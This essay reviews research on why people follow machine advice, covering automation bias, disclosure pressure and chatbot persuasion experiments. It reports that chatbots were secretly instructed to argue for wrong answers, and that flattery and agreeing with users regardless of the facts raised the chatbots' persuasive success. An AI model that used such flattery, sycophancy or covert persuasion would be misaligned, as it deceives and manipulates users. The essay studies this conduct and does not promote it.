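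In another experiment from the same group, people who evaluated a computer while sitting at it rated it more highly than people who did so on paper or at a different machine, as if they were being polite to it. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) and found no such effect. She suggests that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. If she is right, the experiments of the 1990s can't settle how people treat chatbots. Chatbots are newer and hold far better conversations, but users may get used to them too.

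Researchers have since applied similar ideas to language models. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, list trust and rapport among the mechanisms by which AI systems persuade. They describe rapport as a sense of close and harmonious connection, and name several features of a chatbot that could build it along with trust:

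- politeness
- interests that the chatbot appears to share with the user
- mirroring of the user's emotions or behaviour
- praise and flattery
- agreement with the user's opinions, whether or not they are correct
- remarks about the relationship, such as expressions of empathy or of being like the user.

El-Sayed and colleagues draw partly on the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who observed that people agree to requests more readily when they like the person asking. The evidence for the individual features is uneven. Earlier experiments with computers and robots support politeness and mirroring, and support praise under some conditions, but the point about shared interests is a hypothesis carried over from research on people. None of the features tells users whether the chatbot's answers are right. Agreeing with users regardless of the facts makes the answers worse whenever the users are wrong.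 (Trials of warm and personalised chatbots can test whether any of this increases compliance.)

Rapport is also a little different from benevolence. A person can enjoy a salesman's company and still doubt that he has their interests at heart. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that rapport isn't harmful in itself, since it can make people more receptive to sound arguments as well as to manipulation. But they still see a constant risk of deception. In their view, AI systems have no mental states or emotions, so a chatbot that seems to care about the user gives a false impression.

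*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) extends the comparison to the study of how machines come to have authority. It treats trust, fairness and legitimacy as processes that organise relationships between people and machines. On this account, explanations and opportunities to contest a decision can support fair procedures, but they don't guarantee fair outcomes. Tyler's results suggest that users might accept more of a chatbot's advice if it explained itself and let them object, even if the advice were no better.

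### Whether a machine can mean well

A manager can want an employee to do well, but if a chatbot wants nothing, it has no benevolence for users to judge. The obvious solution is to attribute benevolence to its maker, much as Lee and See derived a machine's purpose from its designers.

Judging a machine by its maker's intentions works tolerably for a pump controller, but a chatbot can have several parties behind it. One company may train the model, and another may put it on a website with instructions that users never see. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the hidden instructions came from the researchers, so participants who judged the chatbot by its maker's intentions would have been judging the wrong people. Makers also usually want to earn money, and Mayer and colleagues define benevolence as goodwill apart from profit. A company that makes its chatbot helpful to keep subscribers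 might show ability and integrity, but not clearly benevolence.

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting machines at all. Annette Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trust differs from mere reliance because people feel betrayed, not just disappointed, when it fails. Immanuel Kant's neighbours are said to have told the time by his regular walks. Baier remarks that if he had overslept one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down. Mark Ryan applies a similar distinction in *In AI We Trust* (2020), arguing that people can rely on an AI system but cannot properly trust it, because it has no emotions and cannot bear responsibility for what it does.

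Mayer and colleagues make a similar distinction. They write that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to. Their definition applies only to a party "perceived to act and react with volition". The usual reply to the philosophers also relies on perception, since how people behave depends on what they take the machine to be. If a user thinks a chatbot cares about them, or responds as they would to someone who cared, the effect on compliance may be the same whether or not the chatbot cares.

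Ryan asks whether trust in a machine makes sense, and this reply answers a different question. A psychologist can accept that such trust makes no sense and still study people who feel it. If trust only means being willing to depend on an adviser, people can trust a machine without misunderstanding what it is.

This reply is hard to test, though. Reeves and Nass's participants generally denied that they treated computers as people. If users respond to a chatbot as they would to a well-meaning person, without believing that it is one, researchers can't establish what users attribute to it by asking them. Inferring the attribution from users' compliance would be circular, because the attribution is supposed to explain the compliance. The leader view needs separate evidence of what users attribute to the machine, such as whether they feel guilty about ignoring its advice, or angry rather than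 annoyed when it misleads them.

The two relationships also differ in power, because a manager controls pay and promotion while a chatbot usually controls nothing its user needs. The user is vulnerable because they don't know the answer, which makes the chatbot more like a doctor or a lawyer than a boss. Workplace research therefore applies less well to chatbots, but chatbots are better for studying willing compliance, since users have no punishment to fear. Bligh also describes trust as something leaders and followers create together, and leaders have to decide whether to trust their followers, but a chatbot makes no comparable decision about its user. The relationship may still become closer than a consultation. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expected people to use AI assistants as counsellors and companions, and warned that human-like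 conversation and personalisation make users vulnerable to inappropriate influence.

### Predictions that differ from the learning view

Both views predict that visible errors will reduce trust, because a leader who keeps getting things wrong loses credit for ability. Evidence that people follow accurate machines more than inaccurate ones therefore doesn't favor either view. The views differ in what they predict will happen to trust when a machine's record stays the same but something else changes.

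Suppose two travel chatbots have each given 90 good recommendations out of 100, and users of one then learn that its owner takes a commission from certain hotels. If trust is only an estimate of accuracy based on observed results, the two chatbots should remain equally influential. On the leader view, users should now follow the chatbot whose owner takes commissions less, perhaps even on questions unrelated to hotels, because they now doubt its owner's integrity.

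A careful learner might also become more cautious, since a commission gives users reason to expect worse hotel advice in future. The clearest test would therefore be to ask users how accurate they expect each chatbot to be, and check whether they still comply less with the second chatbot when they expect both to be equally accurate. The same test applies to manner, since the leader view predicts that a friendly adviser will influence users more than a curt one even when they think the two are equally accurate.

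Errors that suggest bad faith should also reduce compliance more, and on a wider range of subjects, than equally serious errors that show a lack of ability. If a chatbot recommends the wrong hotel because it misread a date, users may forgive it or stop asking it about dates. If the mistake happens to benefit the chatbot's owner, they may suspect bad faith and distrust its advice on other subjects too. Trust in an adviser's good faith should also extend to other subjects. Mayer and colleagues tie ability to particular tasks, but someone who thinks an adviser is honest and on their side has a reason to listen to it on a new subject. A user who has come to see a chatbot as a friend through months of talk about their marriage may then follow its advice about investments, even though they have never seen that kind of advice succeed or fail.

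## The view that people follow machines without trusting them

In one experiment, airline pilots were flying simulated trips when the cockpit's alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand that they could check five other indicators of a fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

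Neither the learning view nor the leader view explains this easily. If people comply because they trust a machine's record or its makers' intentions, we would expect pilots who think an alert is not enough to act on not to act on it alone. Other researchers explain compliance by the situation: what else the person has to do, whether they can check the advice, who is watching, and what would happen to them if they refused. On this view, people can follow a machine while having a low opinion of it, or no opinion at all.

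### The founding experiment on automation bias

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested whether people watch their instruments less closely when a computer is also monitoring those instruments. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students each flew eight simulated trials of just over eight minutes. Their most demanding task was using a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so anyone who looked away for too long missed the event.

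Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them the aid was not completely reliable but the other instruments were always accurate. In 100 events, the aid gave the right instruction 88 times, stayed silent six times when the student needed to respond, and gave a wrong instruction six times. Missing an event because the aid is silent is an error of omission. Following a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite contrary information, is an error of commission.

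| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the six events the aid did not announce | 41% | 3% |
| Followed the six wrong instructions | 65% | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Both groups had the same gauges and faced the same six unannounced events, so the difference in omission errors must come from the aid. The groups can't be compared on commission errors, because students without an aid had no wrong instructions to follow.

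These results count against the view that people rely on an aid according to how reliable they think it is. On average, students with the aid thought its instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. All of them also remembered afterwards that the gauges were perfectly accurate. Yet they followed the aid's wrong instructions about two times in three.

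However, the students with the aid did better overall. They averaged almost exactly 88, the score someone would have got by obeying the aid every time and never looking at a gauge. They could have done better by checking the gauges, but ignoring the aid would probably have lowered their scores.

Trust may also explain some of the errors in the experiment. Students who believed that the aid made their responses more accurate made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.59), as did those who said it let them off-load responsibility (0.66). The first belief is close to trust, but people can hand over responsibility to an aid without trusting it. In Skitka's table of correlations, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors (−0.44), as the learning view predicts, although she describes the opposite relationship in the text.

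### Saving effort

Skitka's first explanation is that people stop checking the gauges to save effort, because checking takes attention away from the joystick and the aid is usually right. She and her colleagues also compare the computer to a teammate. People tend to work less hard in groups than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Harkins and Szymanski found in 1989 that people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen when working in groups of three as when working alone.

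If shared responsibility makes people careless, adding a second person may not help. Skitka ran another experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. They missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, regardless of condition. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters also gave the second person 75 multiplication problems.

Some of the first experiment's results count against the effort explanation. Students with the aid found the task just as difficult as students without it, said they tried just as hard, and tracked the target no better. If the aid had saved them much effort, we might expect them to have noticed or to have put that effort into tracking.

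A simple rule, which none of these experiments tested, shows how the cost of checking could matter separately from trust. A person checks advice when:

p × d × L > k

Here p is the user's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is the loss from following wrong advice, and k is what the user loses by checking. Suppose a user thinks an aid is wrong 20 per cent of the time, a check always reveals an error, and following wrong advice loses 10 points. Checking then prevents an average loss of 2 points. The user will check if k is 1 point, but not if they are busy and k is 3, even though their opinion of the aid is the same in both cases.

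### Lacking the time or skill to check

Under the same rule, a user who lacks the knowledge to recognise an error has a d of zero, so checking is pointless however much they distrust the advice. They can only follow it, guess or do nothing. If they think a chatbot has a 40 per cent chance of being right about their firewall settings and their own guess has a 10 per cent chance, following the chatbot is sensible even though they think it is probably wrong. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) found in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* that some of their 15 participants followed a chatbot's bad security advice while doubting it, including one who had never configured a firewall.

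Lack of time has a similar effect. A person who hears a fire alarm in a hotel may think it is probably false but leave out of caution, because staying in a burning building is much worse than standing in a car park for nothing. Caution would not explain the pilots' behaviour, though, since they said that shutting down the engine on the alert alone was the less safe choice.

Aviation Today suggests that self-doubt may sometimes be the cause. A pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that they missed something, rather than that the computer is wrong. Similarly, the plant operators John Lee studied used automation more when they had little confidence in their own ability to control the plant. In these cases, the machine has more influence even though the person's opinion of it has not improved.

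### Complacency as an effect of attention

In a related problem that engineers call complacency, people are worse at detecting faults when a machine runs a task than when they run it by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey argue in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both result from how people divide their attention.

In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, people are prone to complacency when a machine is reliable and they view automation favourably. Whether they become complacent depends largely on what else they have to do. When other tasks compete for their attention, they look less often at the information that would reveal a fault. This usually does no harm because the machine is working, and the longer nothing goes wrong, the less they check. Parasuraman and Manzey call this learned carelessness. It continues until the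 machine fails and the person either notices or suffers the consequences, after which they become more watchful.

This view explains why complacency occurs mostly among people doing several things at once, and why experts are susceptible as well as beginners. Someone with three other tasks may monitor a machine less well than someone with nothing else to do, even if the busier person trusts it less.

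Trust still contributes to the favourable attitude at the start, and it can grow during the uneventful hours. Muir and Moray's operators, for example, monitored their milk plant less the more they trusted it. The learning view therefore describes part of the process but leaves out the competing tasks.

Trust also matters more to some commission errors than to others. A person may follow a wrong instruction because they did not look at the gauge, because they looked but did not take in the reading, or because they looked and decided that the computer was more likely to be right. Deciding in favour of the computer requires some trust in it. Failing to take in the reading is a lapse of attention, and the person may never have weighed the gauge against the computer. Skitka's error rates in the flight experiment combine all three kinds of error.

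### Deference to authority

People may also obey a computer because they see it as an authority. Aviation Today lists this among the explanations for the flight results and adds that people think computers are smarter than they are. But someone who defers to a computer for that reason is trusting its ability, in the sense Mayer and colleagues describe. To show that authority produces compliance without trust, researchers need people who obey an authority they think is wrong.

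In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks whenever that person made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were in fact fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the highest setting, many of them in obvious distress. Participants could keep their small payment even if they stopped, and nobody threatened them.

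Milgram's experiments are good evidence that the situation affects obedience. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants obeyed fully. Refusing him had become easier, though his expertise had not changed. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) cites Milgram's work as early support for the idea that requests create more pressure face to face than from a distance.

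The shock experiments are much weaker evidence that people obey without trust. The experimenter assured participants that the shocks would cause no permanent damage, and they may have believed him, or may have trusted a university not to let anyone be seriously harmed. People can be upset by what they are doing and still trust the person in charge. The experimenter also gave orders rather than advice, and told people who hesitated that they had no other choice. Most people would hardly call this obedience willing, even though it fits the definition of willing compliance.

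A chatbot has less of this kind of authority, because its user can close the window without defying anyone in the room. The comparison fits better when an employer tells staff to follow a program's recommendations, but the staff may then be obeying the employer rather than the program.

### The cost of refusing

People could follow a machine they distrust because overriding it can expose them to blame. Suppose a hospital's software recommends sending a patient home and a doctor disagrees. If the doctor overrides the software and the patient gets worse, the doctor may have to explain why to the hospital or a court, whereas a doctor who had followed it could at least point to the recommendation. How often this leads doctors to comply would depend on the law and the hospital's rules, and in some places following bad advice may be no defence.

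Refusing advice can also be socially awkward. Sah and colleagues provide direct evidence of this in a study of what happens when advisers reveal a conflict of interest. In their first experiment, 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh were paired as adviser and chooser. The chooser had to pick one of two lotteries, each a die roll for small prizes such as gift cards and chocolate bars. Lottery A was clearly better. In a pilot test, 98 per cent of people preferred it, and on average they would have paid about $30 for its prizes, compared with about $11 for lottery B's.

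Some advisers had no conflict of interest, and nearly all their choosers picked A. The other advisers would win a prize themselves only if the chooser picked B. Some of them had to disclose this on the form they handed over with their recommendation, while the rest had to keep it secret. The form also listed all the prizes, so choosers did not need the adviser's knowledge. The choosers then made their choice while the adviser watched.

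The second experiment used larger prizes. In the third, every chooser learned of the conflict, some from the adviser and others from a private note from the experimenters. The results below are for choosers whose adviser recommended the worse lottery. Sah and colleagues measured trust by asking choosers how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the adviser had put their interests first.

| Experiment | How the chooser learned of the conflict | Followed the advice | Trust |
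|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not told | 53% | 3.35 |
| 1 | From the adviser | 81% | 2.86 |
| 2 | Not told | 36% | 3.12 |
| 2 | From the adviser | 82% | 2.48 |
| 3 | From a private note | 52% | 2.76 |
| 3 | From the adviser | 84% | 2.97 |

In the first two experiments, disclosure lowered trust and raised compliance. Poor questionnaires could explain a weak link between trust and compliance, but they less easily explain why the two moved in opposite directions. A disclosure such as "I gain if you choose B" sounds like a request to choose B, and choosers who heard about the conflict from the adviser also reported more discomfort at the thought of refusing and a stronger wish to help. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, after people who give money to a beggar they would have crossed the street to avoid.

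The third experiment supports this explanation. Both groups had the same information about the adviser's incentives, and their trust did not differ significantly, but far fewer people complied when they could refuse without the adviser knowing that they knew. Across the six experiments, four changes reduced the pressure:

- Someone other than the adviser made the disclosure.
- The adviser and the chooser did not both know that the chooser had been told.
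- The chooser could change their mind later.
- The chooser could decide in private.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain describe a second source of pressure in *Insinuation Anxiety*. After an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, people worry that refusing the advice will look like an accusation of bias. This worry persisted whether the conflict was large or small and whether the disclosure was voluntary or required by law, but it diminished when the disclosure came from an outside source.

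This evidence calls for some caution. Choosers rated their trust after making their choice, so some may have marked the adviser down because they were annoyed at having given in. Their average ratings after disclosure were also close to the middle of the scale, which suggests doubt more than distrust. The question covered only the adviser's good intent, which is one ground for trust rather than trust itself. *Insinuation Anxiety* also cites research in which disclosure raised trust.

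The advisers were people, so these results do not establish that a machine would create the same pressure. It may create less, because people normally consult a chatbot in private and can change their minds afterwards, and both conditions reduced the pressure in the experiments. A chatbot also has no prize to lose, although its owner might. Some users may still feel rude refusing its advice, but this is uncertain because Heyselaar failed to reproduce the finding that people are polite to desktop computers. Pressure seems more likely when other people are involved, for example when a bank clerk recommends a loan that a program selected and the customer has to turn the clerk down.

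### Whether not checking is a form of trust

Defenders of the other views can reply that people who don't check are showing trust. People would keep looking at the gauges if they thought relying on the computer would probably kill them. On this argument, effort and workload only determine how much trust people need before they stop checking, and the students who followed the aid trusted it enough for a game with nothing at stake.

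Treating unchecked compliance as a sign of trust has some merit, but if researchers count every case of it as trust, the claim that compliance requires trust becomes true by definition and no experiment could disprove it. They need to measure trust separately, then change the workload or the pressure while keeping the adviser the same. If people check less when they are busy but their opinion of the adviser has not changed, the workload explains the difference.

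The checking rule shows what results such an experiment could produce. Suppose again that participants lose 10 points for each error. A check always reveals an error, but they lose 1 point for each check in a quiet session and 3 in a busy one.

| User's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong | Quiet session | Busy session |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Doesn't check | Doesn't check |
| 20% | Checks | Doesn't check |
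| 50% | Checks | Checks |

These users behave differently from each other in the same session because they trust the machine to different degrees. The change in workload between sessions explains why the user with the 20 per cent estimate checks in only one of them. An experiment that included only people with very high or very low trust would show no effect of workload, and researchers who never varied the workload would attribute all the differences in behaviour to trust.

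The third experiment by Sah and colleagues comes close to this design, with social pressure in place of workload. Compliance differed by 32 percentage points between groups whose trust was about the same. The difference in trust was not statistically significant, but in a sample of 60 pairs that does not prove trust was equal. A version with a machine would also have to measure trust in every condition, because workload could change trust itself. A busy person may trust an aid more because they are glad of the help.

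## Whether trust follows accuracy

People follow accurate machines more than inaccurate ones when they can find out which answers were right. Recent experiments with chatbots suggest that when people can't find out, they may follow a chatbot that is always wrong as readily as one that is always right. Older studies found that trust followed accuracy more closely, largely because their participants received feedback.

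### Stated and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports online judge-adviser experiments in which people predicted whether a speed dater would want to see their date again, with a computer model as the adviser. In the first experiment, 1,994 people made forty predictions each. Some read beforehand that the model had been right in 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of earlier cases, while others read nothing about its accuracy. After twenty predictions, everyone saw their own score and the model's score, and the model's was always 80 per cent.

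The stated figures were all true, because the researchers had built four models with these accuracies. All four made the same predictions for the forty couples, so differences between the groups in how often people followed the model must have come from the figure they had read.

Before participants saw their own score and the model's, they switched to the model's prediction more often if they had read that it was 90 or 95 per cent accurate. Stated accuracy explained about 6 per cent of the variation in switching at that stage, and 1.4 per cent after they saw the scores. Agreement with the model then rose in every group, even among people who had read that it was 95 per cent accurate and saw it score 80 per cent. Yin and colleagues think participants were comparing the model with themselves. Only 3.4 per cent had done as well as the model, so nearly everyone learned that it was better at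 the task than they were.

In another experiment, with 1,042 people, the model got 55, 80 or 100 per cent of its first twenty predictions right, depending on the participant. Its next twenty predictions were the same for everyone. Participants followed it more in the second half if it had done better in the first, whatever accuracy they had read about. Seeing a model do badly could also remove most of the benefit of a high stated accuracy. In a separate test, after participants saw a model get only 55 per cent right, it made no detectable difference whether they had read that its accuracy was 60 or 90 per cent.

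Yu and colleagues had already studied how trust changes over repeated trials. As Yin and colleagues describe the study, people used a simulated system that looked for faulty items on a production line. Nobody told them how accurate the system was, but they received feedback after using it. Their trust settled at a level that corresponded to the system's accuracy, and its failures affected them more than its successes did.

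Feedback can also affect trust more than an explanation of how a model works. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared the two with 1,511 participants and the same speed-dating data. Telling people the outcome after each prediction raised the weight they gave to advice more reliably than explanations did, but it improved their accuracy only a little, partly because they overreacted to single cases. When people followed the model and then found that their own first prediction had been better, they trusted the model less on later questions and often moved their answers away from its advice.

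All of Ahn and colleagues' participants used the same model, so the experiment can't show whether those without feedback would have noticed a worse one. The models in these studies also gave predictions alone or with standard explanations, whereas a chatbot can answer objections and defend a mistake.

### A track record built over four questions

Jones and colleagues gave chatbots different track records over four questions and then measured their influence on a fifth. The chatbots ran on GPT-4.5, a language model OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to build rapport and argue for the assigned answer.

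For the first four questions, the researchers picked two that the participant had confidently got right and two that they had confidently got wrong. A chatbot that was always right agreed with the two correct answers and corrected the two mistakes, while one that was always wrong did the reverse. Other participants had a chatbot that was right half the time. Every chatbot agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, so participants couldn't judge it by how often it agreed with them.

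The chatbot always disagreed with the participant on the fifth question. In the first two experiments, the participant felt very unsure about this question, and the chatbot argued for the correct answer about half the time. The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after every conversation, but the 128 in Experiment 2 did not.

Those two experiments took place at different times and might have attracted different kinds of students, so in Experiment 3 the researchers assigned feedback at random to 420 students. They also made persuasion harder. The fifth question was now the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. About half the participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint from an "LLM Assistant", which named an answer and gave no reasons.

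The table shows how many participants ended up with the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment | Advice | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
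| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |

With feedback, the chatbot that had always been right won far more often in Experiment 1 than the one that had always been wrong. The chatbot that had been right half the time came in between, but the study was too small to separate it clearly from the other two on this measure.

However, reliance followed accuracy only loosely. On a question with two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the user can pick the other answer. A participant who had fully learned the pattern would never have switched to the always-wrong chatbot's answer, yet 61 per cent did, well above the chance rate. Under the updating rule, a high initial opinion of the chatbot could explain this.

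A good record also made people easier to mislead. In Experiment 1, the chatbot that had always been right argued for a wrong answer on the fifth question with 24 participants, and 23 of them accepted it. Across the whole experiment, 51 per cent of participants answered that question correctly before the conversation and 47 per cent did afterwards, while average confidence rose from 21 to 76 per cent.

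Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no detectable difference. In Experiment 2 almost everyone switched, which left little room for a good record to help. Experiment 3 is better evidence because far fewer people switched. The chatbot that had always been wrong did ten points better than the one that had always been right, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The two groups had only 97 people between them, so the margin of error is roughly 20 points either way. A good record might have added up to ten points without being detected, compared with the 46 points it added when people got feedback.

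The design largely rules out the possibility that feedback worked by showing participants how often they were wrong themselves. Everyone had got two of the first four questions right, so the feedback on their first answers was equally good and differed only in what it showed about the adviser.

### What the one-line hints show

When participants received feedback, they followed one-line hints more often if earlier hints had been right, even though such hints have no arguments, no personal style, and little to build a relationship on. Jones and colleagues take this as support for a simple account in which people learn whether a cue is valid. On this account, a participant treats "the assistant recommends A" as a sailor treats a falling barometer, and needs no opinion about the assistant's character.

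Conversation had a large effect of its own, with chatbots winning 42 per cent of the time across Experiment 3 and hints 17 per cent. But on the researchers' main measure, a good record did not help a chatbot significantly more than it helped a hint. If participants had built up something like trust in a leader over four conversations, we might expect the record to matter more for chatbots. On a simple reading, then, the result favours the learning view.

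The evidence that a good record matters more in conversation than for hints is weaker than it may sound. A good record raised the chatbot's success rate by 46 percentage points and the hint's by 19. But the main test compared odds, and there the two effects look more alike: the good record multiplied the odds of success by roughly eight in conversation and roughly five for hints. The figure for hints is also uncertain, because the 6 per cent who followed the always-wrong hint were at most four people. On the researchers' other measure, the change in participants' confidence, the record did matter more in conversation, but the difference was only just significant.

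The hints show that a track record can affect reliance without any relationship. A relationship could still add something, and five short conversations may be too few to form one.

### Reliance that starts high

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and is "lost rather than gained". They had expected participants to be wary at first and to trust the chatbot more as it proved reliable. In Experiment 1, participants sided with the always-right chatbot in 80 per cent of disagreements on the first question and 95 per cent on the fourth. The rate fell from 77 to 54 per cent for the half-right chatbot and from 56 to 35 per cent for the always-wrong one. In Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, the rates showed no consistent change. The fourth experiment tested for a rise from the first question to the last and found no significant one.

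That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, a rate of 80 per cent can't rise very far, and it did rise in Experiment 1. Lack of room can't be the whole explanation, though, because in Experiment 3 people followed hints that were always right 32 per cent of the time at first and 28 per cent of the time on the fourth question, even though feedback had confirmed every hint. Second, Yin and colleagues' participants relied on their model more once they had seen its score. They had watched twenty predictions and then read a summary that compared the model with themselves, which is much clearer evidence than four conversations.

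An early switch also may not reflect trust. People switched to the hint's answer in only about 30 per cent of first disagreements when the hint offered no argument, so much of the chatbot's early success probably came from what it said. The safer conclusion is that reliance, rather than trust, starts high.

### When true claims have an advantage

On the fifth question in Experiments 1 and 2, false claims were just as persuasive as true ones, even though false arguments should be harder to defend because they run into contradictions or clash with something the listener knows. False claims did slightly better in Experiment 1, at 82 per cent against 76, but the difference was not significant. People might not need feedback if they could tell from the conversation that a chatbot was wrong, but in these experiments they did not seem able to.

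Participants felt very unsure about those questions. On the first question, where they felt confident, true claims persuaded them in 84 per cent of disagreements and false claims in 57 per cent, across the first two experiments. Jones and colleagues pooled all four experiments and estimated that the advantage of a true claim was about one percentage point when a participant was 50 per cent confident and 17 points at 90 per cent. Nearly all of it came from people who were right to begin with, who were much harder to persuade when they were more confident.

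The advantage of arguing for the truth also appeared only in conversation. Among participants in Experiment 3 who got no feedback, chatbots won 81 per cent of disagreements on the first four questions when they argued for the truth and 48 per cent when they did not. Hints won 25 per cent when they were correct and 32 per cent when they were not. Discussion seems to help people who already know enough to check what they are told.

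This protection is limited. Participants were at least 90 per cent confident in only about a fifth of their initial answers, and 45 per cent of those answers were wrong. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, where this protection disappears.

Some of the advantage of true claims may have come from the chatbot rather than the listener. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day ten, so it half fills the jar on day nine. When the researchers told the chatbot to argue for day five instead, it abandoned that answer 54 per cent of the time. Across all the questions, language models abandoned false positions in 8 per cent of conversations and true ones in only one of 1,467. Without those conversations, the overall advantage of true claims fell just short of statistical significance, although its link with confidence became stronger.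 The chatbot may also argue better for true answers because it would normally give them anyway.

Surprisingly, participants who resisted the chatbot's false claims did not trust it less afterward. Without feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded participants less often than the always-right one over the first four questions, but just as often on the fifth. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to decide that the adviser was unreliable. If so, the learning view has a problem beyond errors that people cannot see, because some participants apparently suspected an error and still learned nothing about the chatbot from it.

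### Mistakes and deliberate deception

After Experiment 1, participants rated how likely it was that the chatbot had made mistakes, and how likely it was that someone had told it to argue for wrong answers. On a seven-point scale, the always-wrong chatbot scored 5.7 for mistakes and 5.9 for deception. The half-right chatbot scored 4.9 on both, and the always-right one scored 4.3 for mistakes and 4.2 for deception. Participants could see that something was wrong with the always-wrong chatbot, but they couldn't tell that it was following instructions rather than making mistakes.

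Participants could reasonably rate both explanations highly, since a chatbot can be mistaken and misused at the same time. They also had little information to help them choose between the two, because nobody stood to gain if a student got a puzzle about a helium balloon wrong.

The result still matters for the leader view, which predicts that people will punish bad faith more severely than incompetence. They can only do that if they recognise bad faith, and here they had no way to recognise it. Even when people suspect bad faith, they may not punish it. In Experiment 3, participants without feedback rated the always-wrong chatbot as more deceptive than the always-right one, but did not follow its advice any less.

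### Flattery and the effort of thinking

Jones and colleagues also searched the 3,563 conversations from all their experiments for tactics that were associated with success. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and another language model labelled the rest. The clearest result was that when a chatbot flattered a participant who disagreed with it, by complimenting their intelligence or reasoning, its odds of winning were about 1.8 times as high, after allowing for its other tactics. At those odds, a chatbot that succeeded 70 per cent of the time without flattery would succeed about 81 per cent of the time with it.

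Flattery may partly result from successful persuasion, because a chatbot can praise someone who is already coming round. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at the chatbot's opening message and accounted for how the participant had begun. The link between flattery and persuasion remained, which makes it more likely that flattery helps, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they can't rule out other explanations.

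The researchers also looked for traits that made people easier to persuade. The clearest was a low need for cognition, meaning less enjoyment of hard thinking. Participants who scored one standard deviation lower on need for cognition were about four percentage points more likely to switch. The effect is small, and after the researchers corrected for the number of traits they tested, it was significant for changes in confidence but narrowly missed significance for switching.

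Students who reported more training in physics, logic or probability started out more accurate and more confident on those subjects, but they were no better at resisting the chatbot. These exploratory effects were all much smaller than the effect of feedback.

### People who judged advisers without feedback

Two earlier studies had found that people can sometimes tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback, and Jones and colleagues expected the same. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiment (2000), people estimated the dates of historical events, such as the signing of the US constitution. The adviser gave a year and a range. Yaniv and Kleinberger thought participants could have judged advisers in several ways. A range from 1100 to 2020 shows that the adviser has little idea. A guess of 1450 is absurd to anyone who knows roughly when the United States began. Someone who half remembers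 the date (1787) may find a guess of 1778 plausible and think better of the adviser.

A two-option question reveals much less about an adviser's accuracy. If a chatbot says that a balloon in an accelerating car moves backwards, a participant who thinks it moves forwards learns only that they disagree. The answer can't be wildly wrong, and it comes without a range. The chatbot can also explain away anything that sounds odd about its answer.

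Numerical answers are not always enough for people to judge an adviser's accuracy, though. In *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti, 2021), 75 people estimated the distance between two dots on a screen, saw a partner's estimate, and then adjusted their own. They received no feedback in any of the 66 rounds. The partner's average error was about 10 per cent of the distance and the participants' about 20 per cent, but participants rated themselves as slightly more accurate. They had no half-remembered fact to check the partner's estimate against, so they could easily blame the partner when the two estimates differed. People misjudged a good adviser in this experiment, but all the partners were equally accurate, so it did not test whether they would have noticed a bad one.

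Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found another way in which people judge advisers, through agreement. Their participants came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. This can work surprisingly well. If a question has two options and the two parties make independent errors, they agree with probability:

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose a person is right 70 per cent of the time. An adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time will agree with them on 66 per cent of questions, while one who is guessing will agree on only 50 per cent. The person can therefore pick out the better adviser without learning any of the correct answers.

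The method fails when p is 0.5, because agreement is then 50 per cent however good the adviser is. Jones and colleagues' students got 49 per cent of the original questions right. The researchers also fixed agreement at two questions out of four, which removed any remaining signal.

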